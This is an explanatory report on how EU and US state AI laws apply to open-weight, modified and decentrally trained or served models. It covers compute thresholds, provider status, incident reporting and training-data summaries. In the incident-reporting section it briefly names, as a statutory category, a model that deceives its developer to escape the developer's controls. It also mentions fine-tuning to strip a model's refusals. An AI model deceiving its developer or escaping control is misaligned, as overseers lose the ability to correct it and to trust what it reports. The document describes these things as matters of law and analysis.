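# Can AI Transparency, Provenance and Licensing Laws Regulate Decentralised Systems?

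## What do these laws require, and what makes an AI system decentralised?

AI transparency, provenance and licensing laws apply to the people who build and supply AI models. Transparency rules require developers to publish information about a model's safety or the data used to train it. Provenance rules require a mark on AI-made text, images, sound or video that shows its origin. The strictest proposals are licensing rules, which would forbid some models until a public authority approves them. The European Union, the United States and China have all adopted or proposed at least one of these kinds of rule, designed mostly around companies that train a model, keep it on their own servers and sell access to it.

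Decentralised AI departs from that arrangement. An AI system is decentralised to the extent that no single party controls its training, its copies or its operation. A company that posts its model online for anyone to copy gives up some control but keeps much of it. A model that strangers trained together, and that other strangers run, may have no obvious owner. Whether the laws reach such systems depends on what each duty requires and who holds which parts of the system when the duty must be met.

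### The life of a model

The developer (whoever trains the model) starts by collecting text, images or other material, much of it from the web. A program then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes fairly ordinary training data for a language model, with about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text followed by a blend of some 14 billion tokens that included instructions, code and mathematics.

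Next, a program trains the model on this material by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, a little at a time so that it predicts the next token better. The resulting numbers are called the weights. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

Regulators gauge the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and several laws set a compute threshold, an amount of FLOP above which duties begin. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, gives a rule of thumb in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models:

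C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so C is 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12), or about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly five times the 10^23 threshold at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose, and about a twentieth of the 10^25 threshold at which EU law presumes a model has the most advanced capabilities and adds heavier duties.

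The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. An outsider can apply it easily because it needs only two published numbers. The guidelines also allow a count based on chips, hours of use, peak speed and utilisation, but that method needs records that a scattered group of volunteers may not have kept.

The developer then decides how to release the model. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and users send requests to it through a website or a programming interface (API). For an open-weight model, the developer publishes a file that anyone can download, run and modify.

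Modifying a model takes much less computation than the original training. The most common method, fine-tuning, continues the training on a small, chosen set of examples. For Covenant-72B, that stage used 14.8 billion tokens, a little over 1 per cent of the main run. People also merge the weights of several models, or compress a model by storing each weight less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. Hosts make the resulting models available, either by storing weights for download or by running models on their own hardware and selling access. The last groups are the deployers, who use the model in their own work or products, and the people who read, see or hear its output.

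The legal rules for modifying a model depend on who modifies it. The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of the large training run and considers it the same model whatever the same provider later does to it. Separate rules apply when someone else changes it.

### Four kinds of law, and two kinds of licence

The rules on published safety information apply around the time of release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test for and limit serious risks. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill in the US House that would also require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight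 bill introduced in House*. Some safety duties continue after release. Under EU law, the provider of a model above the 10^25 presumption must keep assessing and reducing the model's risks for as long as it is in use.

Training-data disclosure concerns choices the developer made at the start, although the duty to publish usually arises only when the model reaches the market. The EU requires a public summary of the content used for training, including for open-source releases. Only the people who assembled the data can write this summary with any confidence, because nobody can determine the list of sources from the model's weights.

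Content marking applies later, when the model produces something. The mark may be a visible label, metadata attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself that software can detect. Lawmakers can put the duty to apply it on whoever supplies the generating tool or on whoever publishes the result. The REAL Act, a minor American bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), takes the second approach and would make federal officials disclose AI-generated content in their publications.

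A government licence is official permission required before training, releasing or using a model. According to CSIS, OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, though the political climate has since changed a great deal. The EU's rules for general-purpose models do not require a licence. A developer who expects to cross 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, but does not have to wait for approval.

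The word "licence" has a second meaning in this field. A software licence is a private document in which a developer sets the terms for using, changing and sharing its model. The Beijing company Moonshot AI attached one to Kimi K3, a model whose weights it published in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reports that a business that sells access to language models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. No government official approved these terms. If a user breaks them, it is up to Moonshot to notice and sue, whereas a state can punish people for acting without a government licence whether or not any developer objects.

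Software licences also help distinguish open-weight from open-source. Open-source software normally comes with its source code and a standard licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* explains that open-weight models come only with downloadable weights, often under custom terms on commercial use, branding or redistribution. The training data and code may stay private. That is why Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* does not count Kimi K3 as fully open source.

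People who run these models at home also disagree about what "open-source" means. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum on running models locally. They found purists who want all the data and code needed to rebuild a model, purists who care only about the freedoms in the licence, and pragmatists who will take anything useful. EU law takes a middle position. Its exemptions for "free and open-source" models depend on the licence, public weights and some information on design and use, but do not require developers to release the training data.

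### Four forms of decentralisation

#### A company publishes its weights

Moonshot again published a model's weights in early November 2026, this time for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at a time, and its licence lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute it, subject to two conditions for large businesses.

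Moonshot still has the training data, its own paid service, its name on the product and the decision about what to release next. It no longer controls the copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public.

In practice, the model's size limits how far copies spread. By the figures in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the file takes up about 5.6 terabytes at ordinary precision and 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is far too large for a home computer. Anyone may download the model, but most users will run it through hosts that have the necessary hardware, and regulators can find those hosts.

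#### Strangers modify the weights and republish them

Meta's Llama models are the best-known case, and the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA is named after them. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts from the forum between March 2023 and January 2025. They cite earlier work on "developer intermediaries" who publish altered versions of other people's models, some to make them more efficient and some as artistic expression. Other users edit the weights so that the model no longer refuses any request.

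The original developer keeps very little beyond its licence, which may have little effect. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Llama models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's terms expressly prohibited. The modifier has the new training examples and controls the account that uploaded the file, while the host controls the download page. Hugging Face, the main repository, listed more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. It can take down any page, but this does not affect copies that people have already made.

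#### Many parties train one model together

Covenant-72B is the largest clear example. Its contributors joined over ordinary internet connections without needing approval and could leave when they wished. Lidin and colleagues expected each to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which provide far more computing power than a hobbyist's gaming computer.

Agora, a system from Pluralis Research, came closer to that picture. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. By the rule of thumb, that run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is an eighteenth of what Covenant-72B used and below even the lower EU threshold.

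Both projects kept a central component. In Covenant-72B, a program called a validator scored each contribution and chose which ones entered the model in every round. In Agora, a single gatekeeper admitted machines to the run and assigned them their part of the model. The Agora paper states that no party possesses the full weights, since each participant holds only one slice. But Pluralis hosted the service that saved the state of the run as it progressed, so I read that claim as true of the contributors but less clearly true of the company.

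In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call training distributed when one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as large AI companies already do, and decentralised when a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates them. They write that no training protocol had become fully decentralised by July 2025. Neither Covenant-72B nor Agora is fully decentralised, because the first has a validator and the second has a gatekeeper.

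#### Many parties run a model with no central server

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, across volunteers' computers. BLOOM needs 352 gigabytes of memory, far more than any consumer graphics card has, so Petals split it by layers, the successive steps of its calculation. Each volunteer's machine held a few consecutive layers and announced them in a distributed hash table, a directory that the participants keep between them. A user's computer looked up a chain of machines that together held the whole model, passed its data along the chain, and found a replacement if a machine dropped out.

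With 14 machines in Europe and North America, the system ran 0.83 steps a second, each producing roughly one token, which was slow but usable. Newer software schedules the work better. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.58 times the throughput of earlier decentralised systems on average, again on volunteers' machines.

The researchers who built Petals wrote the software and ran a demonstration website, but a swarm of this kind has no operator who could switch the model off. Commercial networks can still have an operator. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four powers that a network can hand over one at a time: owning the computers, keeping the records, judging whether the work was honest, and releasing payment. It places BeeNet, a live network that pays people for the use of their graphics cards, at the first stage only. BeeNet's operator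 still dispatches jobs, audits them and settles accounts. All 32 of the paper's test requests came back with the same hardware label, so it is unclear how much independent owners contribute even to the computing.

### What the laws take for granted

A legal duty needs somebody to carry it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies one version of this assumption in proposals to monitor computing power, most of which presume that frontier training happens in centralised, identifiable data centres. For AI laws in general the assumption comes to four conditions:

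- **Identity:** the authorities can find out who the responsible party is.
- **Reach:** that party, or its property or business, is somewhere the law can act against it.
- **Control:** the party can still change, restrict or withdraw the model after release.
- **Means:** the party has the money, skill and information to comply.

Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, has a name, an address in the EU and the resources to test models and write documentation. Özcan and colleagues note reports that it committed to the EU's voluntary code of practice. The only condition it fails is control. Moonshot is in the same position with Chinese regulators, but it is less certain that EU or US regulators could reach it.

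How much the loss of control matters depends on the duty. A developer can finish a safety report or a training-data summary by release day, whatever later happens to the copies, but it can hardly keep reducing a model's risks once the model is on thousands of machines it doesn't know about.

An anonymous modified model can fail on all four counts. Suppose somebody downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it to remove its refusals and uploads the result under a pseudonym. The authorities may not learn who did it or in which country, and once others have copied the file, its maker cannot withdraw it. The maker also lacks the means to comply fully. They may be short of money, and they could not describe the original training data if ordered to, because they never saw it.

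The large networks meet the conditions better than their reputation suggests. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, published the weights for anyone to use, so its position resembles Mistral's, which is weak on control but much less so on the other conditions. BeeNet has an operator who could meet every condition. Petals is a harder case because each volunteer holds a few layers and none can stop the service alone. For now, the law is harder to apply to an anonymous altered file than to a training run with hundreds of participants. That could change if networks develop as Lin and Zhang want, with the operator's remaining powers passing to the participants in stages until a network can survive the exit of any single operator.

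## Who is legally responsible once a model's weights are public?

Under both EU law and the new American state laws, the original developer of most open-weight models remains the responsible party, and an unrelated person who modifies the model has almost no legal duties. The EU places duties on whoever first supplies a model in Europe, and someone who later modifies it takes on duties only if they use a great deal of compute to do so. California and New York place duties on anyone who has trained a model above a very high compute threshold, whether its weights are open or closed. The Illinois legislature has passed a similar bill.

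### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places the duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if the model is free. A hobbyist working alone can therefore in principle be a provider.

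Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a first upload to a public repository and a first release through an API or cloud service as examples. Under the guidelines, if a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the provider is the developer, not the host. If many contributors develop a model for a collaborative, the collaborative's coordinator is usually the provider.

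The words "commercial activity" in the definition may exclude people who modify a model without being paid, however much compute they use. Moonshot gives away Kimi K3's weights but also sells access to the model, so its release is plainly commercial. Someone who uploads an altered copy under a pseudonym and earns nothing from it is much less likely to be engaged in commercial activity. The guidelines leave such questions to case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

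A developer's terms can also shift responsibility to a business that uses its model. Suppose a company outside the EU releases a model abroad and a European business builds it into a product. The foreign company remains the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU, in which case the European business becomes the provider. That business must then provide documentation for a model it did not train, and it may have no way to get the information it needs.

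### The exemption for free and open-source models

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the EU AI Act as of 27 July 2026, lists four main duties that a provider of a general-purpose model normally has. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model as free and open-source is exempt from the two documentation duties, but it must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, and it still has a general duty to cooperate with regulators.

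The exemption also removes a non-EU provider's duty to appoint a representative inside the EU. This is an odd duty to remove, because foreign developers of open-weight models are already harder to reach than European ones, and the representative would have given regulators someone to contact.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model, and choose a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission's guidelines disqualify licences that allow only research use, forbid redistribution, set limits by number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. They also treat some free releases as paid, such as those that charge commercial users above a certain scale. Under these guidelines, Kimi K3 almost certainly does not qualify, because Moonshot requires larger businesses to sign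 a separate agreement. Many models that the press calls open source would lose the exemption for similar reasons.

A licence may still restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. For example, a developer can prohibit weapons work without losing the exemption.

The provider of a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models, must provide the full documentation whatever the model's licence. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities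 or impact are equivalent.

The largest open-weight models may well be in this class. Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion training tokens, counting only the 104 billion parameters active at a time. Covenant-72B is far below that threshold and could use the exemption if its licence qualifies.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model, but for open weights that can mean little more than deleting the download page.

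### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act does not specify how much change turns a modifier into a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

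The threshold is a fraction because further training on the same amount of data takes more FLOP for a large model than for a small one. A fixed number of FLOP would have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

If a modifier does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

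A modifier who crosses this threshold becomes a provider but ordinarily has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the safety duties for such models.

Consider a stranger who downloads a model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on one billion tokens. The original developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the systemic-risk presumption. By the rule of thumb, the fine-tuning takes:

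6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is 0.0014 per cent of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model, so the stranger has no obligations as the provider of a general-purpose model. They would become a provider only above 10^25 FLOP, which on this model means training on about 24 trillion tokens. If they did not know the original figure, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply, which is still nearly 8,000 times what they used.

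The European Commission set the threshold so that most fine-tuning will stay below it and people can build on existing models without heavy paperwork, according to its *General FAQ*. In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

Computation is a poor measure of how dangerous some modifications are. Removing a model's refusals can take very little training, yet it may alter the risk more than months of extra training on ordinary text. The legal test mentions systemic risk separately from capabilities, and the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission has room to argue that a small but dangerous modification makes the person who made it a provider, though it has given modifiers little reason to expect this.

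The original developer, rather than the modifier, is probably responsible for the small change. The guidelines make large-scale modifiers responsible on the ground that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk. This implies that a developer should foresee changes that take little compute. On this reading, whoever released the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model should have considered, before publishing the weights, what a stranger could do to it by training it on a billion tokens. The guidelines do not state this explicitly, but it is the most sensible way to fill the gap, because only the developer has systemic-risk duties and its best chance to act on them is before release.

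There is another gap in how the guidelines treat merged models. Suppose somebody averages the weights of two open models, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the merged model's cumulative total includes the training of both, which gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the threshold for presuming systemic risk, although both original models were below it. But the one-third criterion is based only on the computation used for the modification, and averaging weights takes almost none. It is unclear whether the person who merged the models has become the provider of a systemic-risk model or has no duties at all.

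### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to the text of California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's official listing, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives the Act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

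Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern. In mid-2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* still listed the bill as awaiting the governor's signature.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Passed; awaiting signature in mid-2026 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
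| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Also defined by revenue |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Required for large developers |
| Ownership filing with the state | No | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to $3 million for later violations |

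AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. When frontier developers release a model, they must publish a transparency report giving its release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact them. They must also report critical safety incidents.

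A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and comply with it. The framework covers their approach to catastrophic risks, whether they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased weights. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in their transparency reports, and they normally send the state a summary every three months of the risks from using their models internally.

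Only large developers face fines. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but the penalty section does not apply to it. Size depends on revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has few customers counts as small.

New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adds a filing requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners, its offices and three contacts. It must renew the statement at least every two years, and failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The original RAISE Act also had a test that would have covered models whose training computation cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI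 Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version uses California's tests instead.

Neither California nor New York exempts open weights or adds duties for them. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which closely fits an open-weight release. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison mentions no special treatment of open weights in Illinois. New York does exempt accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, whether or not they publish the weights.

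The laws do accommodate open release by leaving out the duty an open-weight developer would have found hardest to meet, which is being able to shut down a model and its derivatives. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, included this duty, but CSIS finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept it.

The state laws are even lighter on modifiers than the EU's. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, counting the original training run and any fine-tuning they apply to an earlier model. The natural reading is that someone who modifies another company's model does not count that company's computing power. They would need to use more than 10^26 operations themselves to qualify, and the state laws have no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule below that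 threshold.

In the worked example, the state laws do not cover even the original developer, because the model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the computation they require. The same model is presumed to have systemic risk in Europe but is not a frontier model in California.

Jointly trained models could fall into a legal gap for a different reason. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert, so a training collective could in principle be a frontier developer. But it would count as a large frontier developer only if it had $500 million in revenue, and a group of volunteers has no revenue.

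### Which duties still work after release

Requiring a developer to publish a safety framework works about as well for open weights as for closed ones. The public can read the framework, and a state attorney general can compare the developer's conduct with its promises. The same is true of transparency reports and the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, because all of these rules concern the developer's own behaviour, regardless of who holds copies of the weights.

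Some of the promises in a framework, however, are less effective once a model's weights are public. A company that serves a closed model can promise to block dangerous requests and suspend abusive accounts, but if it publishes the weights, those measures apply only to its own service. A credible framework for an open-weight model therefore has to rely mainly on testing before release and on the decision whether to release at all.

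Publishing a model's weights weakens incident reporting much more. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Neither law requires a developer to monitor copies on other people's machines. If somebody runs a downloaded model offline and uses it in an attack, the developer may never learn that its model was involved, in which case the deadline never starts.

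The definitions narrow the duty further. Both states recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, that causes death or injury.** An open-weight licence usually authorises anyone to copy and modify the weights, so most of what strangers do with them would not count.
- **A model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls.** This can happen only where the developer has controls over the model, which it lacks for copies run by others.
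- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** The statutes do not say whose control must be lost, and a developer could argue that it gave up control on purpose.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** This does cover misuse of open weights, but it requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

A stranger could therefore use an open frontier model to commit a serious crime with a dozen victims, and the developer might not have to report it, even if it knew all about it. The EU's threshold is much lower. Its definition of a serious incident includes one death, serious harm to a person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. More events would qualify, but a European developer is no more able to see what happens on a stranger's computer.

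Both states also accept incident reports from members of the public. For open-weight models, these are probably more useful than developers' reports, because a victim, a security researcher or a company that runs the model for customers may see incidents that the developer cannot. But they have no duty to report, and they would have to work out which model was involved.

In one narrow area, the EU has adjusted a developer's duty to its degree of control. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Its explanatory recitals suggest that providers who keep effective control, for instance through a website, could track and report methods of misuse. When users get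 round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source.

That approach seems better suited to open weights than a uniform incident duty. It still requires the developer to build in safeguards before release, but it doesn't assume that every copy can be supervised. Its weak point is the word "reasonable", because a developer could defend doing very little after release by pointing to its own decision to give up control.

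### What open-weight developers disclose

Most documentation for open-weight models is voluntary, and it usually takes the form of a model card, a page on the download site that describes the model, its performance and its limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. The study searched them for safety-related keywords based on a risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute, and recorded whether each model had a licence and an acceptable-use policy.

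Of the 500 models, 498 had a model card, and 376 had safety fields. Information security was the most common subject, appearing in 288 cards, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256 and harmful bias in 183. While 425 models had an explicit licence, only 106 had an acceptable-use policy.

The amount of safety text depended largely on the developer. Meta and Google used more of the keywords than Alibaba did for Qwen. A model's popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in safety text, so users evidently do not push developers to improve documentation by choosing better-documented models.

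The keyword method probably overstates how much safety information the model cards contain. A vague warning that a model "may generate harmful content" can count as safety information even if it describes no test or result. The method could also be too harsh on some cards, since the developer of a small model may have no reason to discuss nuclear weapons. The 500 most popular models are likely to be better documented than the many thousands of altered versions that few people download. The study is good evidence of how often developers mention safety, but much weaker evidence of how well they assess it.

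Even so, it raises doubts about the EU exemption. The Act excuses open-source providers from formal documentation partly on the theory that publishing the weights and some usage information makes a model transparent. Chae and colleagues found that model cards rarely explain in a standard way which other models shaped the one being released, for instance by generating its training data, and an ordinary user can't learn this from the weights. A business choosing between two fine-tuned models may be unable to tell whether one got its safety behaviour from a careful developer or from an unknown third model.

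Acceptable-use policies do little to fill the gap, because a developer cannot count on passing responsibility to its users by contract. About 61 per cent of the models came with permissive software licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which grant broad rights and leave no real room for restrictions on use. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences do not mention it. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user never had to accept or even notice. It is also doubtful whether copyright protects model weights, and a licence is much weaker without it.

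### Should small developers have lighter duties?

One reason for lighter rules on small developers of open models is cost. A university group or a five-person company cannot maintain a compliance department, and a fixed cost falls hardest on those with the least money. California's legislature wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". EU lawmakers also say that open-source models support research and growth. Outsiders can study an open model directly, which they can't do with a closed one.

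The present tests also have the advantage of being simple. A developer can estimate how much computation it will use before training begins, and it knows last year's revenue. Capability is harder to establish, so if the law depended on it, small developers would have to pay for testing just to learn whether they were covered.

Critics reply that a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model any less dangerous in the hands of a terrorist who downloads it. California's legislature partly conceded this in the same statute. It found that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

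Training computation is also becoming a less reliable indicator of capability. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Commission's guidelines do not count the larger model's training towards the smaller model's total, although they do count the computation used to generate private training data. A distilled model could therefore gain considerable ability from a model above 10^25 FLOP while its own total remains well below that figure.

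The critics have the better case on testing before release. Revenue is a poor basis for deciding which models to check for help with biological weapons, especially when the developer plans to publish the weights and cannot recall them afterwards. It is a sensible basis for deciding who should pay for annual audits or file quarterly reports, so a small developer could be excused from those and still have to run, or let someone else run, a few specific tests.

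California could move in this direction through an annual review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must take advice from the open-source community and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

The EU already combines the two approaches, using 10^25 FLOP as a first filter and letting the Commission designate smaller models that are just as capable. This answers much of the objection about cost, because the regulator picks out the exceptions. But the duties of a designated model's provider begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, so the Commission first has to find out who the provider is.

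## Do training-data disclosure laws reach open and modified models?

Developers of open-weight models have to disclose their training data in both the EU and California. EU law exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork but not from the public summary of training content, and California's law has no open-source exemption. Both laws require less of people who modify someone else's model. A typical fine-tuner doesn't have to disclose anything in the EU. California's law appears to cover many fine-tuners, but it requires them to disclose only the data they added.

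### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that providers must use for the summary. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others, such as people whose personal data a developer collected, exercise their rights.

The required detail depends on where the data came from:

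- **Public datasets:** the provider names and links every large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type.
- **Scraped websites:** the provider names its crawlers, gives the dates of collection and lists the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **Licensed data:** the provider says only whether it has such deals and whether they cover text, images or something else.
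- **User data:** the provider describes which of its services the data came from.
- **Synthetic data:** the provider names the AI models that generated it.

The provider reports the total amount of training text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Covenant-72B, with 1.1 trillion tokens, would fall in the same box as a model trained on a thousandth as much. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises these ranges. The group had proposed precise figures for the size and make-up of each dataset.

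Providers do not have to list individual works, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, will not check for them. A novelist can therefore learn that a provider scraped a certain website but not that it used a certain novel. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers answer questions about domains missing from the list.

EU copyright law generally allows people to mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. Every provider must also have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. The template encourages providers to publish a summary of the policy but does not require it. In early 2026 it was still undecided which technical signals should count as an opt-out, and the Commission had just closed a consultation on the question, according to CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026). An author who opts out after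 an open-weight model is released may keep their work out of the developer's next model, but not out of copies that people have already downloaded.

A modifier who crosses the one-third threshold summarises only the content they added, but must also name the original model and link to its summary if there is one.

### California's AB 2013 and the federal proposals

AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians, with no minimum for computation or revenue. A developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets on its website, covering twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists several, including the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted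 material or personal information.

California's statute defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. Fine-tuning counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. The stranger in the earlier worked example, who fell far below the EU's threshold, could well be a developer under this definition. Their summary would be short, because the duty concerns data "used by the developer", which most naturally means the examples they added. The statute sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair business practices, which seems unlikely over a hobbyist's upload.

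Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

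xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief of May 2026, which Moreno (2026) describes in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, the company called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". California replied in July that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it gives consumers facts that help them choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of the state. The law remains enforceable while the appeal is pending.

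The commercial-speech argument fits xAI better than a volunteer who gives away a fine-tuned model. The volunteer isn't selling a product, so a court might apply a stricter test to a law that compels them to speak.

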